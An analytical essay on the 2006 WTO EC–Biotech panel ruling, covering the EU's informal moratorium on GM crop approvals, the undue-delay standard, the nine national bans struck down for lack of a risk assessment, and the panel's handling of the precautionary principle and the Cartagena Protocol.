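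Much of the complainants' case failed as a result. Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment, and Article 2.2, which requires sufficient scientific evidence, apply only to SPS measures, and the moratorium was not one. The panel found that these articles did not require the EU to have a risk assessment or sufficient evidence for a decision of this kind, without finding that it had either. The panel also rejected the claims about milder alternatives, inconsistent levels of protection and failure to publish the moratorium.

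Because of this classification, the panel concluded that Argentina had not shown that the general moratorium broke the treaty. Argentina had challenged the moratorium under the articles on science and discrimination, among others, but had used the rule against undue delay only in its claims about individual applications. The United States and Canada challenged the same moratorium on the same evidence and won because they had also argued that it caused undue delay.

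### When a delay is undue

The remaining rule was the first clause of Annex C(1)(a), which requires governments to begin and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". It applied because the EU's approval procedures were subject to the SPS Agreement regardless of how the moratorium itself was classified. Because the rule concerns procedures, the United States and Canada had to show that the moratorium had led to undue delay in at least one application, not just that it existed.

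The panel interpreted undue delay as an "unjustifiable loss of time". The United States had argued that both the reason for a delay and its length mattered, but the panel gave more weight to the reason, according to Oliva and Zarrilli. A government must act as quickly as can be expected in the circumstances, so delay is judged case by case, not against a fixed deadline.

Under the test, a government may take as long as it reasonably needs "to determine with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its requirements, provided those requirements are compatible with WTO law. For example, a two-year delay is justified if an authority needs a two-year feeding study to judge whether a new maize is toxic, but not if it already has the study, has no further questions and leaves the application untouched.

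This standard gives careful regulators leeway. "Adequate confidence" is less than certainty, but the government chooses how strict its requirements are, and stricter requirements usually take longer to check. Oliva and Zarrilli considered this flexibility critical for developing countries, which may not have the staff or money to assess products quickly.

### The reasons for the moratorium

Because the EU denied that a moratorium existed, it could not easily explain why it had adopted one. The panel had to work out the possible reasons partly by inference from the EU's arguments. It considered two: that the old legislation was inadequate, and that the science was changing and called for a prudent and precautionary approach.

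The first reason was close to what the five governments had said in 1999, when they tied their suspension to new rules on labelling and traceability. The panel did not accept it. A government may take the time it needs to check whether products meet its requirements, but the EU adopted the labelling and traceability rules only in September 2003, so checking products against them could not justify a delay during the moratorium.

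The panel added that if labelling or traceability was important enough to hold up an approval, the EU could have dealt with the gap by making it a condition of each product's approval. A seed company would then have had a decision on its application, and would have had to choose between labelling its maize and staying out of the market.

This part of the ruling is demanding for a government that discovers in good faith that its law is out of date, because legislatures are slow. The EU needed more than three years to replace the 1990 directive after the Commission first proposed amendments. The panel objected to leaving applications undecided during that time, not to rewriting the law. Oliva and Zarrilli highlighted this finding because many developing countries were then writing or revising their own biotechnology laws.

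The second reason was evolving science combined with the need for precaution. The panel agreed that a government may take a prudent and precautionary approach while it examines an application, as part of taking the time it reasonably needs to be adequately confident. But the approach had to have limits, or it would "swallow the discipline". A new technology can nearly always be researched further, so if the prospect of better evidence were enough to justify waiting, almost no delay would be undue.

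The panel also rejected the idea that a lack of evidence leaves a government unable to decide, since Article 5.7 allows provisional measures in that situation. A government could provisionally refuse an application because evidence was insufficient, and a trading partner could challenge that refusal on its scientific merits, but insufficient evidence did not justify leaving the application unanswered.

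The panel found that neither reason justified the delays. In both cases, it objected that officials had used a general concern to stop work on every product when they could have addressed that concern in decisions on individual products.

Under this reasoning, a government may still wait for data it needs to judge a particular risk, ask further questions when new findings bear on a product, and take longer over a difficult application than an easy one. It may also refuse approval. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a commentary on the panel's interim report of February 2006, stressed that the ruling left every country free to adopt strict biosafety laws and to reject applications. According to the commentary, the panel had only criticized the EU for not applying its own rules properly.

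The panel also did not rule out all general moratoria. It examined the reasons for this one and found them inadequate. A moratorium would presumably pass the same test if, for example, new experiments suggested that a technique used in every modified crop had an unexpected toxic effect. Regulators could then no longer be adequately confident in any of the pending products, and suspending all approvals would give scientists time to examine the finding. The EU had no such finding to cite in June 1999.

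### The 27 applications

The panel examined the approval procedure for MS8/RF3, a genetically modified oilseed rape, to decide whether the moratorium had caused undue delay in at least one case. The Commission had failed to call the regulatory committee back to vote on the product. The panel found that the moratorium had led to undue delay in this procedure, which was enough to establish a breach.

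It then examined the complaints about individual products, where it had to reach a separate conclusion on each. A one-page WTO summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, gives the result: undue delay in 24 of 27 procedures. Twenty of the 27 were applications under the directives on releasing modified organisms, and seven were under the 1997 regulation on novel foods. The delays in dispute arose at five different steps:

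| Step at which the application was held up | Who had to act | Procedures examined |
|---|---|---|
| Handling by national authorities | Member states | 14 |
| Sending a draft decision to the regulatory committee | Commission | 6 |
| Calling the committee back for a vote | Commission | 3 |
| Sending a proposal to the Council | Commission | 2 |
| Giving final written consent | France | 2 |

The Commission was responsible for the disputed step in 11 of the 27 procedures, even though its members had called on governments to end the moratorium. Under the treaty, the EU was responsible for delays caused by any of its authorities.

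The clearest case was MS1/RF1, one of the two types of oilseed rape that France blocked at the last step. France received the application in April 1995, and the Commission approved it 26 months later, in June 1997. The complaint did not cover those 26 months.

Checking the product had taken 26 months and ended in a decision in its favour. When the directive expired in October 2002, five years and four months later, France had still not given its final written consent. The panel found that France had held back "despite a clear legal obligation to give written consent". Because the scientific assessment was over, France could not say that it was still determining whether the crop met EU requirements.

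This delay also began two years before the five governments' declaration. The findings on individual products did not depend on the general moratorium, so a government could lose over a single neglected application even if it had no wider policy.

The panel reached a different conclusion on the potato. The potato's application had been pending for more than seven years, longer than France had withheld its consent for the oilseed rape. The United States pointed out that before the moratorium the EU had completed every approval under the 1990 directive in less than three years. Yet the panel considered that the complainant had not sufficiently established that the delay was undue. Canada had found this product's history compatible with both sides' explanations. The result confirms what the panel had said about length, that a complainant has to show that time was lost without a good reason and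 cannot rely on the length of the delay alone.

### A ruling on a policy that might have ended

The EU asked the panel not to rule on the moratorium. It argued that even if a moratorium had existed, it had ended after the WTO set up the panel, so there was nothing left to rule on. The panel noted that the EU had approved two products in 2004, but said it could rule on any measure in force when the case began, even if the measure later ended. It also thought a ruling would help secure a lasting solution, since member states still opposed approvals and an unwritten moratorium could return as informally as it had started.

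Deciding what to recommend was more difficult. In its interim report, sent to the parties in February 2006, the panel found that the moratorium had ceased to exist and made no recommendation about it. The complainants objected. The EU submitted new documents to strengthen its position, including a Spanish consent from October 2004 and a German one from February 2006. The panel refused to consider them because the interim review was not the stage for new evidence, and it noted that the German document had been submitted without a translation.

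In the final report, the panel expressed no view on whether the moratorium had ended. For the benefit of the United States and Canada, it recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with the treaty "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The EU complained that this left it defending itself against a moving target. The panel replied that it had defined the measure clearly and that a qualified recommendation protected the interests of all sides.

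Sungjoon Cho, a professor of trade law writing in the days after the ruling's release, thought that the panel had contradicted itself. In a blog post, *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), he argued that the panel should have decided either that the moratorium was over and the issue was moot, or that it continued. In his commentary for ASIL he added that almost any abandoned measure could come back, so the panel's reasoning would allow rulings on all of them. His objection has some logical force. But an unannounced halt can also end without an announcement, and if a few approvals were enough to stop a case, a government could approve a few products whenever a ruling was due. The conditional recommendation dealt with that risk, but it left the parties to argue about whether the EU had complied.

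### Was it a ban?

Cho mainly criticized the panel for treating the moratorium as a matter of procedure. He wrote that a moratorium is a ban, whether or not it has a basis in law, and cited an old dispute over Thai cigarettes in which a GATT panel had treated a similar informal halt as a prohibited import restriction. He also pointed to a tension in the ruling. The panel had found that the EU's approval legislation was an SPS measure, and the moratorium was the way the EU applied that legislation. If so, the moratorium should have been an SPS measure too, and the panel would have had to ask whether the EU had based it on a risk assessment.

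Cho suspected that the panel confined itself to delay for political reasons. A decision under Article 5.1 would have angered one side or the other, while a ruling on delay gave the complainants a victory and spared the EU a finding that its policy lacked a scientific basis. He called the result "politically savvy but legally ambivalent". However, he offered no evidence of the panel members' intentions, and they could also have reached this result through an honest reading of two different treaty provisions.

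*Prior Approval Systems and the Substance – Procedure Dichotomy*, a 2008 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, similarly argued that the EU's decision amounted to a substantive ban on marketing all the products, although the panel had treated it as a procedural delay. The article called the panel's treatment surprising from the standpoint of wider international law and predicted that an absolute distinction between substance and procedure would not be sustainable in the longer term.

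The same article suggests that the panel probably wanted to avoid casting doubt on systems of prior approval, a concern that the treaty's negotiating history supported. This is also the best defence of the panel. Many governments keep medicines, pesticides or food additives off the market until somebody has assessed them. Every such system temporarily bans products without a completed risk assessment, because the ban gives regulators time to carry one out. If this waiting period counted as an SPS measure under Article 5.1, a government would need a finished assessment before it could lawfully take the time to make one.

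Critics can reply that this problem does not arise once the assessment is complete. The EU's scientific committees had already cleared many of the products, and for these the halt no longer served to gather information. A panel could have protected ordinary waiting periods and still held that a delay amounts to a ban when officials have finished their checks and decided not to approve anything. That rule would have been more complicated, but it would have fit the case of the oilseed rape in France better.

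In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because the panel's approach only postpones the scientific test. A government that has caused undue delay has to finish the procedure. If it approves the product, the complainant gets what it wanted. If it refuses, the complainant can challenge the refusal under Articles 2.2 and 5.1 as a decision about the product's risks. The EU therefore could not have kept the crops out permanently just because the panel treated its policy as a delay.

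A government can still gain time by postponing a decision. A company whose product is held up has to wait for a ruling that the authorities must decide, then for the decision, and possibly for a second dispute about the decision's scientific basis. A government that openly bans the same product has to defend the science in the first dispute. The panel's distinction therefore gives some advantage to the less transparent policy, as the United States had warned when it argued that an unwritten suspension should face the same rules as a written one.

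The weakest step in the panel's reasoning is probably its finding that the EU had not applied the moratorium to achieve its level of protection. The five governments had cited precaution when they announced their suspension, and the United States quoted officials who said that the moratorium protected citizens and the environment. These look like the aims of an SPS measure. The panel could answer that the governments expected the new legislation to provide the protection, and that the moratorium only suspended approvals until the legislation was in place. That fairly describes what the five governments demanded in 1999. But while the moratorium lasted, it kept the products away from European fields and consumers as effectively as a ban would have.

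## 2006: the ruling against nine national bans for lack of a risk assessment

The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural delay, so it did not examine whether the EU had scientific grounds for it. It did examine the science behind the nine national bans, which six governments had placed on products the EU had already approved. Oliva and Zarrilli report that the panel classified these bans as SPS measures based on their purpose, form and trade effects. Each government therefore needed a risk assessment under Article 5.1 and sufficient scientific evidence under Article 2.2.

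| Government | Products it banned | Number of bans |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Bt-176, MON 810 and T25 maize | 3 |
| France | MS1/RF1 and Topas 19/2 oilseed rape | 2 |
| Germany | Bt-176 maize | 1 |
| Greece | Topas 19/2 oilseed rape | 1 |
| Italy | Foods made from Bt-11, MON 809, MON 810 and T25 maize | 1 |
| Luxembourg | Bt-176 maize | 1 |

Four of the maize types (Bt-11, Bt-176, MON 809 and MON 810) carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, so they produce a toxin that kills certain insects. T25 maize and both types of oilseed rape tolerate a herbicide. Italy imposed its single ban under the 1997 regulation on novel foods, and it covered foods that companies had put on the market through the simplified route. The other five governments acted under the 1990 directive. France's ban on MS1/RF1 concerned an earlier approval of that plant, not the application that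 France was holding up at the last step.

The complainants had brought their case against the EU as a whole, so the EU had to defend all nine bans. Its lawyers were in an awkward position because, to win, they had to persuade the panel that the EU's own scientists had left the question of safety open.

### What the EU's scientists had concluded

The EU's scientific committees had assessed the products favourably. After the governments banned the products, the committees reviewed the governments' reasons and confirmed their own earlier conclusions.

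For example, Austria banned T25 maize in April 2000 and notified the Commission, which sent Austria's material to the Scientific Committee on Plants. In November 2000 the committee replied that the material contained no new scientific information that would change its original assessment. That assessment had found no evidence that T25 posed a greater risk to health or the environment than ordinary maize.

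The panel found that both the original opinions and the later reviews met the treaty's definition of a risk assessment. The EU did not dispute this, and would have had difficulty doing so because it had relied on such opinions to approve the crops.

The EU had two defences left. It could show that the governments had their own risk assessments supporting the bans, or that there was too little evidence for an adequate assessment, in which case Article 5.7 might allow a provisional ban.

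### Austria's evidence

Austria had prohibited MON 810 since June 1999, according to *EFSA*, a news item from ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops. The government explained the ban in a "reasons document" that cited recent research. Its main concerns were that the Bt toxin might harm insects other than its target pests and that those pests might become resistant to it.

The best-known study it cited was *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae*, a laboratory experiment by John Losey and colleagues. They fed caterpillars of the monarch, a North American butterfly, milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from a Bt maize. These caterpillars ate less and grew more slowly than others that had eaten no Bt pollen. Losey's team wrote that the result had "potentially profound implications for the conservation of monarch butterflies". They reasoned that maize covered so much of the region that its pollen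 might reach a large share of the milkweed.

The panel noted that the pollen came from a Bt maize other than MON 810. It also found that Losey's team had described what might happen to wild monarchs without evaluating how likely it was. Doing so would have required finding out, for example, how much pollen settles on milkweed near maize fields and how many caterpillars are feeding there when it does.

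Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues had studied the green lacewing, whose larvae eat crop pests. In one experiment they fed the larvae a liquid diet containing the Bt toxin, and in another they fed them plant-eating insects that had eaten Bt maize. In both, more larvae died than in the comparison groups.

After the first experiment, Hilbeck's team wrote that someone would have to test how well lacewings hunt under field conditions before drawing conclusions about ecological relevance. After the second, they wrote that they could not yet say how laboratory results might translate to the field. The panel relied on these caveats, reasoning that if the researchers could not say what would happen in a maize field, they had not evaluated the likelihood of harm there. It concluded that neither study was a risk assessment, though both might be relevant to one.

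The panel also objected that the lacewings in the first experiment had eaten a liquid diet instead of Bt plants. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (Herwig 2008) notes that lacewings are predators and do not feed on maize. The objection about diet was therefore weak, but the one about field conditions did not depend on it.

The reasons document had the same fault as the studies. The panel found that Austria had evaluated neither the likelihood of a pest or disease spreading nor the potential for harm from food or feed. Austria had listed possible effects and cited supporting research, but had not worked out from this how serious the danger was. It had also written that for some groups of insects the risk of resistance "cannot be assessed conclusively based on the available data". The panel took this as further confirmation that Austria had not assessed that risk.

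That sentence could equally have helped Austria. A government that relies on Article 5.7 has to say that the data do not allow an adequate assessment, and Austria had said roughly that about one of its two main concerns. Whether Austria could use this argument depended on how the panel read the article.

The EU also submitted an Austrian study from March 2003 on toxic and allergic effects. It dealt with how authorities assessed such effects, and the panel held that criticising the procedure was different from evaluating how a particular maize would affect the people or animals that ate it. Austria's case on T25 relied heavily on reservations of this kind, which might have been a good reason to improve the procedure but provided little information about T25 itself.

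Germany's ban on Bt-176 raised a more serious concern, about antibiotic resistance. Developers often added a gene for antibiotic resistance to a modified plant to help identify the cells that had taken up the new DNA. The Öko-Institut, a German research body, warned that such genes could spread through farming, animal feed and human food, and give bacteria another way to become resistant. It called the risk "not negligible" and recommended that developers stop using the genes.

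The panel accepted that the institute had asserted a potential for harm to health, but found that the institute had not evaluated it. The study had only a few paragraphs on modified plants as a source of resistance, and did not estimate how likely Bt-176 was to spread disease.

The panel's reading is demanding, because the treaty's test for food and feed is "the potential for adverse effects", with no mention of likelihood. The institute had described a mechanism and explained why it mattered. The panel could fairly ask for more than a few paragraphs, but it did not say how much more would have been enough. After this ruling, a government would know that a list of possibilities is inadequate, but it would know little about what an adequate assessment requires.

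### From a finished assessment to a breach

The EU won an argument about the burden of proof. Canada had described Article 5.7 as an exception, which a defendant would have to prove that it met. The panel held that it was a right, so the complainants had to show that the bans failed at least one of its four conditions. That turned out to be easy. Put in logical order, the panel's reasoning ran as follows:

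1. The EU's scientific committees had carried out risk assessments of the banned products.
2. The evidence available when the governments imposed their bans was therefore sufficient for a risk assessment.
3. Article 5.7 applies only where the evidence is insufficient for one, so the governments could not defend their bans as provisional measures.
4. Article 5.1 therefore applied, and each ban needed the support of a risk assessment.
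5. The governments had no adequate assessment of their own, which left only the favourable ones, and a total ban had no rational relationship to an assessment that found no added risk.

On the last step, the EU argued that a measure could be "based on" an assessment without conforming to it. The panel agreed that "based on" did not mean "conform to", and earlier rulings had required only that an assessment reasonably support the measure. But the panel saw no such support for Austria's complete ban on T25. It added that if a government could ignore favourable assessments, carrying them out would become "a mere formality".

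The panel found that all nine bans breached Article 5.1 and, by implication, Article 2.2. According to the WTO's summary, a ban without a proper risk assessment could "be presumed to be maintained without sufficient scientific evidence".

That presumption is broader than it needed to be. In *New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006), a blog post on the interim report, the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn objected that a government without a correct risk assessment may still have good evidence in some other form. The point did not affect the result, because a breach of Article 5.1 was enough for the complainants to win.

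According to an autumn 2006 report reprinted in Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*, the governments could comply with the ruling either by revoking the bans or by producing a risk assessment that justified them.

### Sufficient for whom?

The EU had disputed the second step of this reasoning. It argued, as Oliva and Zarrilli explain, that whether evidence is sufficient depends on the concerns of the legislator who must decide whether to act, and on the level of protection that legislator has chosen. A government that will accept almost no risk might need to know more than one that will accept some.

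The panel agreed that evidence had to be sufficient for a particular purpose, but held that this purpose was a risk assessment under Article 5.1. The level of protection matters later, when a government chooses its measure, but has no bearing on whether a risk exists or how large it is. The panel did not think scientists needed to know a country's "acceptable level of risk" to assess these things objectively. A risk assessment also still counted as one even if a particular government thought it imprecise.

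The panel was right that a country's tolerance for risk does not change the risk, but it can change how precise an estimate has to be. A study might show that a crop harms fewer than one consumer in a thousand without showing that it harms fewer than one in a million. That study would be enough for a government that accepts the first level of risk, but not for one that insists on the second. Under the panel's reading, both governments have sufficient evidence because somebody has completed an assessment.

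Pauwelyn thought the finding was also in tension with the Appellate Body's 1998 ruling on hormones in beef. That ruling said that a panel deciding whether evidence is sufficient should remember that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when a risk is irreversible, such as a danger to life. The tension is limited because the Appellate Body was discussing whether evidence could support a measure under Article 2.2, while the panel was deciding when Article 5.7 became available.

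The EU also argued that Austria had acted on a minority scientific view, as the hormones ruling allowed. The panel read this narrowly, as referring to a divergent view within the same risk assessment as the mainstream one, and nobody had shown it any dissent in the favourable assessments of T25. The panel also noted that the experts it had consulted did not support the idea that these crops posed a life-threatening or imminent danger. The Appellate Body had thought a minority view carried particular weight when there was such a danger.

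Under this rule, a scientist's objection helps a cautious government only if it appears in an official assessment or if the scientist produces a complete assessment that supports it. Neither the treaty text nor the hormones ruling clearly requires this. Scientists often challenge an assessment by publishing a short paper on the part they think is wrong, and such a paper can be right without covering everything else.

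The panel left some room for bans based on uncertainties recorded in the favourable assessments themselves. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, it observed that the EU had not identified any uncertainties in those documents or explained why they would warrant a ban. A government whose assessment listed many uncertainties would have had a stronger basis for a ban than Austria did.

The panel also refused to consider studies that appeared after 29 August 2003, the day the WTO set it up. This excluded new work Austria had submitted on allergies, toxicity and gene transfer, which Pauwelyn thought looked important. He argued that panels in SPS cases should consider evidence up to their decision, or at least until the end of the debates. A cut-off gives both sides a fixed record to argue about, but it also means that a panel could rule against a ban that newer science already justified. The government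 would then have to prove its case again when the parties argued about compliance.

### When an assessment reveals how little is known

The strongest criticism concerns the second step in the panel's reasoning, where it inferred from the existence of an assessment that the evidence was sufficient. Vecchione (2012), in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, argues that the panel failed to distinguish the information that goes into an assessment from the assessment's conclusions. Scientists can assess every available study and still not know whether one thing causes another.

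Researchers also usually discover that the evidence is insufficient only by attempting an assessment. If the attempt counts as proof that the evidence was sufficient, a government that wants to keep its right to act provisionally has a reason not to commission an assessment.

The Appellate Body's test refers to an *adequate* assessment, so a government could argue that an inconclusive one was inadequate. The EU's committees had reached favourable conclusions, however, so the panel did not have to decide how to treat an inconclusive assessment.

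The lacewing studies show how a government can get stuck. Hilbeck's team wanted field tests before drawing conclusions about nature. A large trial might expose wild insects to the harm that worried the researchers, while a small one might not settle the question. Until someone runs the tests, a government cannot evaluate the likelihood of harm in the field. But if an official committee has already assessed the crop using the data available to it, then on the panel's reading the government cannot claim that the evidence is insufficient either.

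Herwig argues more broadly that the panel's deterministic view of risk does not suit new technologies about which little is known. Scientists may know, for instance, that a substance causes cancer but not how the danger varies with the dose. They then cannot calculate the probability that a given exposure will make someone ill, even though the concern is not speculative. Herwig would give governments more scope for precaution in such cases while still policing protectionism. A food regulator might be able to pass the panel's test here, since the treaty requires only an evaluation of potential harm from food, but a regulator worried about an ecosystem would find it harder.

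### Proving an absence of evidence

Vecchione also questions whether the EU gained anything from its victory on the burden of proof. The complainants could meet their burden by producing the committees' assessments. The EU then had to show that the evidence was insufficient, which meant undermining work that its own institutions had accepted. The obvious way to do this is with new findings, but findings strong enough to overturn an assessment may also be strong enough to support a new one, in which case the government has to rely on Article 5.1 rather than Article 5.7.

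Vecchione distinguishes two stages in how scientific conclusions change. First, new results cast doubt on an accepted conclusion. Then researchers establish a better one, which may take years. Provisional measures are most useful between the two stages, when regulators have reason to distrust the old conclusion but do not have a new one. According to Vecchione, the panel ignored the first stage and asked only for the second.

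Pauwelyn gave an example of the same problem. If Austria found new evidence that genetically modified crops were deadly, it should surely be able to ban them provisionally while its scientists prepared a full assessment. On the panel's reasoning it could not, because the EU's earlier assessment had permanently established that the evidence was sufficient, a result Pauwelyn called "absurd".

He also found that the ruling pointed the other way in its discussion of undue delay, where the panel seemed to accept that new evidence could justify a decision "to suspend all final approvals pending an appropriate assessment". A government could thus stop approving a whole class of products because of a worrying discovery, but could not use the same discovery to restrict a product already on sale until it had completed a new assessment. If the discovery is serious, the products people are already eating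 are the more urgent problem, though there may be reasons to treat approved products differently, since farmers and traders already depend on them.

Oliva and Zarrilli saw a risk that if one government's assessment shows that evidence is sufficient, another government could lose the right to take provisional measures against the same product, even if it had no part in the assessment. The panel did not have to decide this, because the EU was responsible for both the committees and the member states that disagreed with them. A country with different crops, wildlife or eating habits could also argue that a foreign assessment did not address its own risks.

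### The danger of a permanent provisional ban

The case for the panel's approach is that a looser one might let any remaining doubt justify a ban indefinitely. Every risk assessment leaves something unexamined, and a government can nearly always find a scientist who wants another study. If such doubts were enough to make the evidence insufficient, a government under pressure from farmers seeking protection from imports could cite them, call its ban provisional and keep it despite a favourable assessment.

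The panel had reason to worry about this. The committees had considered and rejected the governments' objections, and the governments had kept their bans. Austria's material on T25 consisted largely of general reservations, so a panel could have upheld that ban only by giving very great weight to doubt itself.

Still, insufficient evidence is only the first condition of Article 5.7, which also requires research and a timely review. Pauwelyn suggested that the panel could have accepted the evidence as insufficient and instead faulted the governments for failing to complete a more objective assessment in time. Austria would then have had to explain what it had done since 1999 to find out whether Bt maize harmed insects in the field. The panel decided the case on the first condition, so it did not have to ask.

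This would have been a better ground for the ruling, at least for the bans that rested on real experiments. A government could have reacted to a new finding but would have had to do the research afterwards. But this ground would have been less certain to stop an evasive government, because a panel would have had to judge how hard each government had tried.

It would not have required giving up the first condition either. A panel can ask whether new evidence gives a specific and credible reason to doubt an existing assessment. A general wish for further study would not meet that test, but a finished replacement assessment would not be necessary. The Appellate Body moved towards this position in 2008. Losey's and Hilbeck's experiments might have passed such a test for some Bt crops, although the scientific committees' reviews would have counted against them. The objections to T25 probably would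 have failed it.

The Commission later asked the European Food Safety Authority whether Austria had new information that would affect the environmental risk assessment of MON 810 and T25. ISAAA reports that more than eight years after Austria first banned the two crops, the authority found no new scientific evidence that would justify a ban.

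## 2006: what the panel said on precaution, other treaties and laws with several purposes

The EU also asked the panel to read the SPS Agreement in light of international environmental law, which generally allows for more scientific uncertainty. Read that way, words like "undue" and "insufficient" might have given governments more discretion. The EU relied on the precautionary principle, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, but the panel relied on none of them.

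### The legal status of the precautionary principle

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States had joined neither of the two treaties. The EU could still have invoked precaution against it if precaution had become a rule of customary international law or one of the general principles of law that international courts also recognise. Customary rules can bind states without a treaty, and they arise when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

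The EU argued that precaution had become a "fully-fledged and general principle of international law". It traced the principle from the UN's World Charter for Nature in 1982 through the Rio Declaration to the treaties on climate, biodiversity and biosafety. It also cited approval laws in Australia, Switzerland and New Zealand, and the Indian Supreme Court's use of the principle.

The United States replied that precaution has no single agreed wording, and preferred to call it an "approach". It argued that states cannot know what precaution requires of them if its content is unclear, and that they cannot share a practice they all define differently. The objection was fair, because the weak and strong versions of the principle require very different things of a government, and the EU would have had to say which had become law.

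The panel declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was general or customary international law. The panel noted that many treaties and national laws applied the principle, though most of them were environmental, and that scholars disagreed about its legal status. No international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and two judges who discussed it in a 1999 case about bluefin tuna had both been unwilling to do so. Since the question was unsettled, the panel wrote, "prudence suggests" not resolving it, particularly if the case could be decided without an answer.

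Here the panel followed the Appellate Body's 1998 ruling on the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, in which the Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to take a position on such an abstract question. It did hold that precaution does not excuse a breach of the SPS Agreement or free a panel from reading the treaty in the normal way. It also found precaution reflected outside Article 5.7, in the preamble and in Article 3.3, which recognise that a government may choose a higher level of protection than international standards imply.

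The Appellate Body has remarked that responsible governments act prudently when a risk is irreversible. This remark is probably more useful to a cautious government than a ruling on whether the precautionary principle is law would be, because it applies either way. But it concerned human health, and it did not remove the duty to carry out a risk assessment.

Oliva and Zarrilli found the panel's reason for not deciding whether precaution was a general principle of international law unconvincing. The panel had accepted that precaution, if it was such a principle, could count as a rule that an interpreter must take into account, but said it could dispose of the case without settling the question.

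The panel's position would be sound if precaution could not have affected any interpretation in the case. The panel said that when a treaty provision has more than one permissible meaning, the interpreter should choose the one that fits better with outside rules. But the parties had argued at length over two meanings of "insufficient" in Article 5.7, and the EU's was the more precautionary. The panel needed to explain why the EU's reading was not permissible, or answer the question it had avoided.

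In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, called precaution a guiding principle for interpreting the relevant rules, along with equity and sustainable development. It listed these principles separately from customary duties, such as the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and said that they are not standalone obligations within the climate treaties. A government could cite the opinion to support a cautious reading of an ambiguous rule, but would have difficulty using it to prove that precaution is customary law. The court was also not interpreting trade law.

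### Why the Biosafety Protocol did not count

The Cartagena Protocol, a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, deals with living modified organisms that cross borders. It was the EU's most relevant source because it was written for products like those in the dispute. Under Article 10(6), scientific uncertainty about the extent of a possible harm to biodiversity does not prevent an importing country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm.

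The EU wanted the panel to use the Protocol to interpret WTO law, but did not claim that the Protocol overrode it. It relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31(3)(c) of that convention requires an interpreter to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel agreed that a treaty such as the Protocol was a rule of international law, so the argument was about who "the parties" are.

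They could be the governments in the dispute, or all the governments that have joined the treaty under interpretation. The panel chose the second meaning, so another treaty has to be taken into account only if it binds every WTO member. It gave several reasons:

- The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Where its drafters meant the parties to a dispute, in Article 66, they said so.
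- A neighbouring clause lets later practice affect a treaty's meaning only if the practice establishes the agreement of "the parties", and the Appellate Body seemed to have read this as all of them.
- Article 31(3)(c) is compulsory and can tip an interpretation one way or the other. Limiting it to rules that bind all the treaty's members helps to keep their obligations consistent.
- A sovereign state would have little reason to accept a rule under which treaties it had refused to join could change the meaning of one it had joined.

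On this reading, neither of the EU's treaties qualified. The United States had signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but never ratified it, so it was not a party. It had not signed the Protocol, and Argentina and Canada had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The Protocol also entered into force on 11 September 2003, thirteen days after the WTO set up the panel.

The panel would not have had to consider the Protocol on the narrower reading either, because none of the three complainants was a party to it. Our World Is Not for Sale's *Final GMO panel limits application of MEAs in future WTO disputes* pointed out that the choice between the two readings matters more for later disputes. (MEAs are multilateral environmental agreements.) The choice could also have mattered here for the Convention on Biological Diversity, which Canada and Argentina had ratified. Their complaints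 were legally separate from the American one, so a panel that applied the narrower reading to each complaint separately might have had to consider the convention in those two cases.

Almost no treaty has every WTO member as a party. Oliva and Zarrilli report that the Protocol had 135 ratifications by early 2007, but these did not include every WTO member. Several developing countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, had used the Protocol as the basis for strict laws on modified crops, and could now expect a WTO panel to give the Protocol very little weight. The trade lawyer Brendan McGivern concluded that for environmental treaties this part of the Vienna Convention had become "a dead letter". An AI treaty would face the same obstacle if even one WTO member did not join.

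Critics argued that the definition of "party" does not settle the question, because governments in a WTO dispute are always also parties to the WTO treaties. They pointed out that the clause refers to rules "applicable in the relations between" the parties, although its drafters could have required the rules to be in force for all of them. They also argued that the panel overstated the danger of inconsistent rulings, since an interpreter only has to take an outside rule into account and may still decide that other considerations outweigh it.

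The critics answered the point about consent by noting that Article 3.1 of the SPS Agreement already requires governments to base their measures on international standards, including standards that some of them had no part in writing. This answer is less persuasive because every WTO member agreed to Article 3.1 when it joined, whereas the United States never agreed to anything similar for the Biosafety Protocol. A more promising suggestion was that panels decide case by case, considering how open the negotiations on the other treaty were and whether the objecting state had a chance to influence them. The United States might not have won on that test, but governments would find it harder to predict which treaties a panel would use.

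The panel's reading also met resistance at the UN. The International Law Commission, which studies and codifies international law for the UN, had set up a group to examine how international law was splitting into specialised fields such as trade and environmental law. *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, reports that the group's study openly disagreed with the panel while the ruling was still a supposedly confidential draft. According to the study, an outside treaty did not need the support of all WTO members. The group's formal conclusions, which the commission commended to the General Assembly, were more ambiguous.

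The panel took no position on whether it would be entitled to use an outside treaty that bound all the governments in a dispute, but not all WTO members, if those governments all wanted it to. Governments that join a treaty restricting some product would therefore have a better argument against each other than against a country that stayed out.

### Using a treaty like a dictionary

The EU had an awkward precedent to put to the panel. In a 1998 dispute about American restrictions on imported shrimp, the Appellate Body decided that "exhaustible natural resources" in the GATT included living creatures. It cited several modern environmental treaties in support, including some that the United States had not ratified, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity.

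The panel reconciled this with its own approach by separating what an interpreter must consider from what it may consider. Lawyers often use dictionaries to find the ordinary meaning of a word, and other treaties can provide the same kind of evidence, even if they bind no one in the dispute. A panel may consult these treaties if it finds them "informative", but it doesn't have to. The panel sensibly cautioned that a treaty can mislead about a word's ordinary meaning, because negotiators sometimes give a word a special meaning as part of a compromise.

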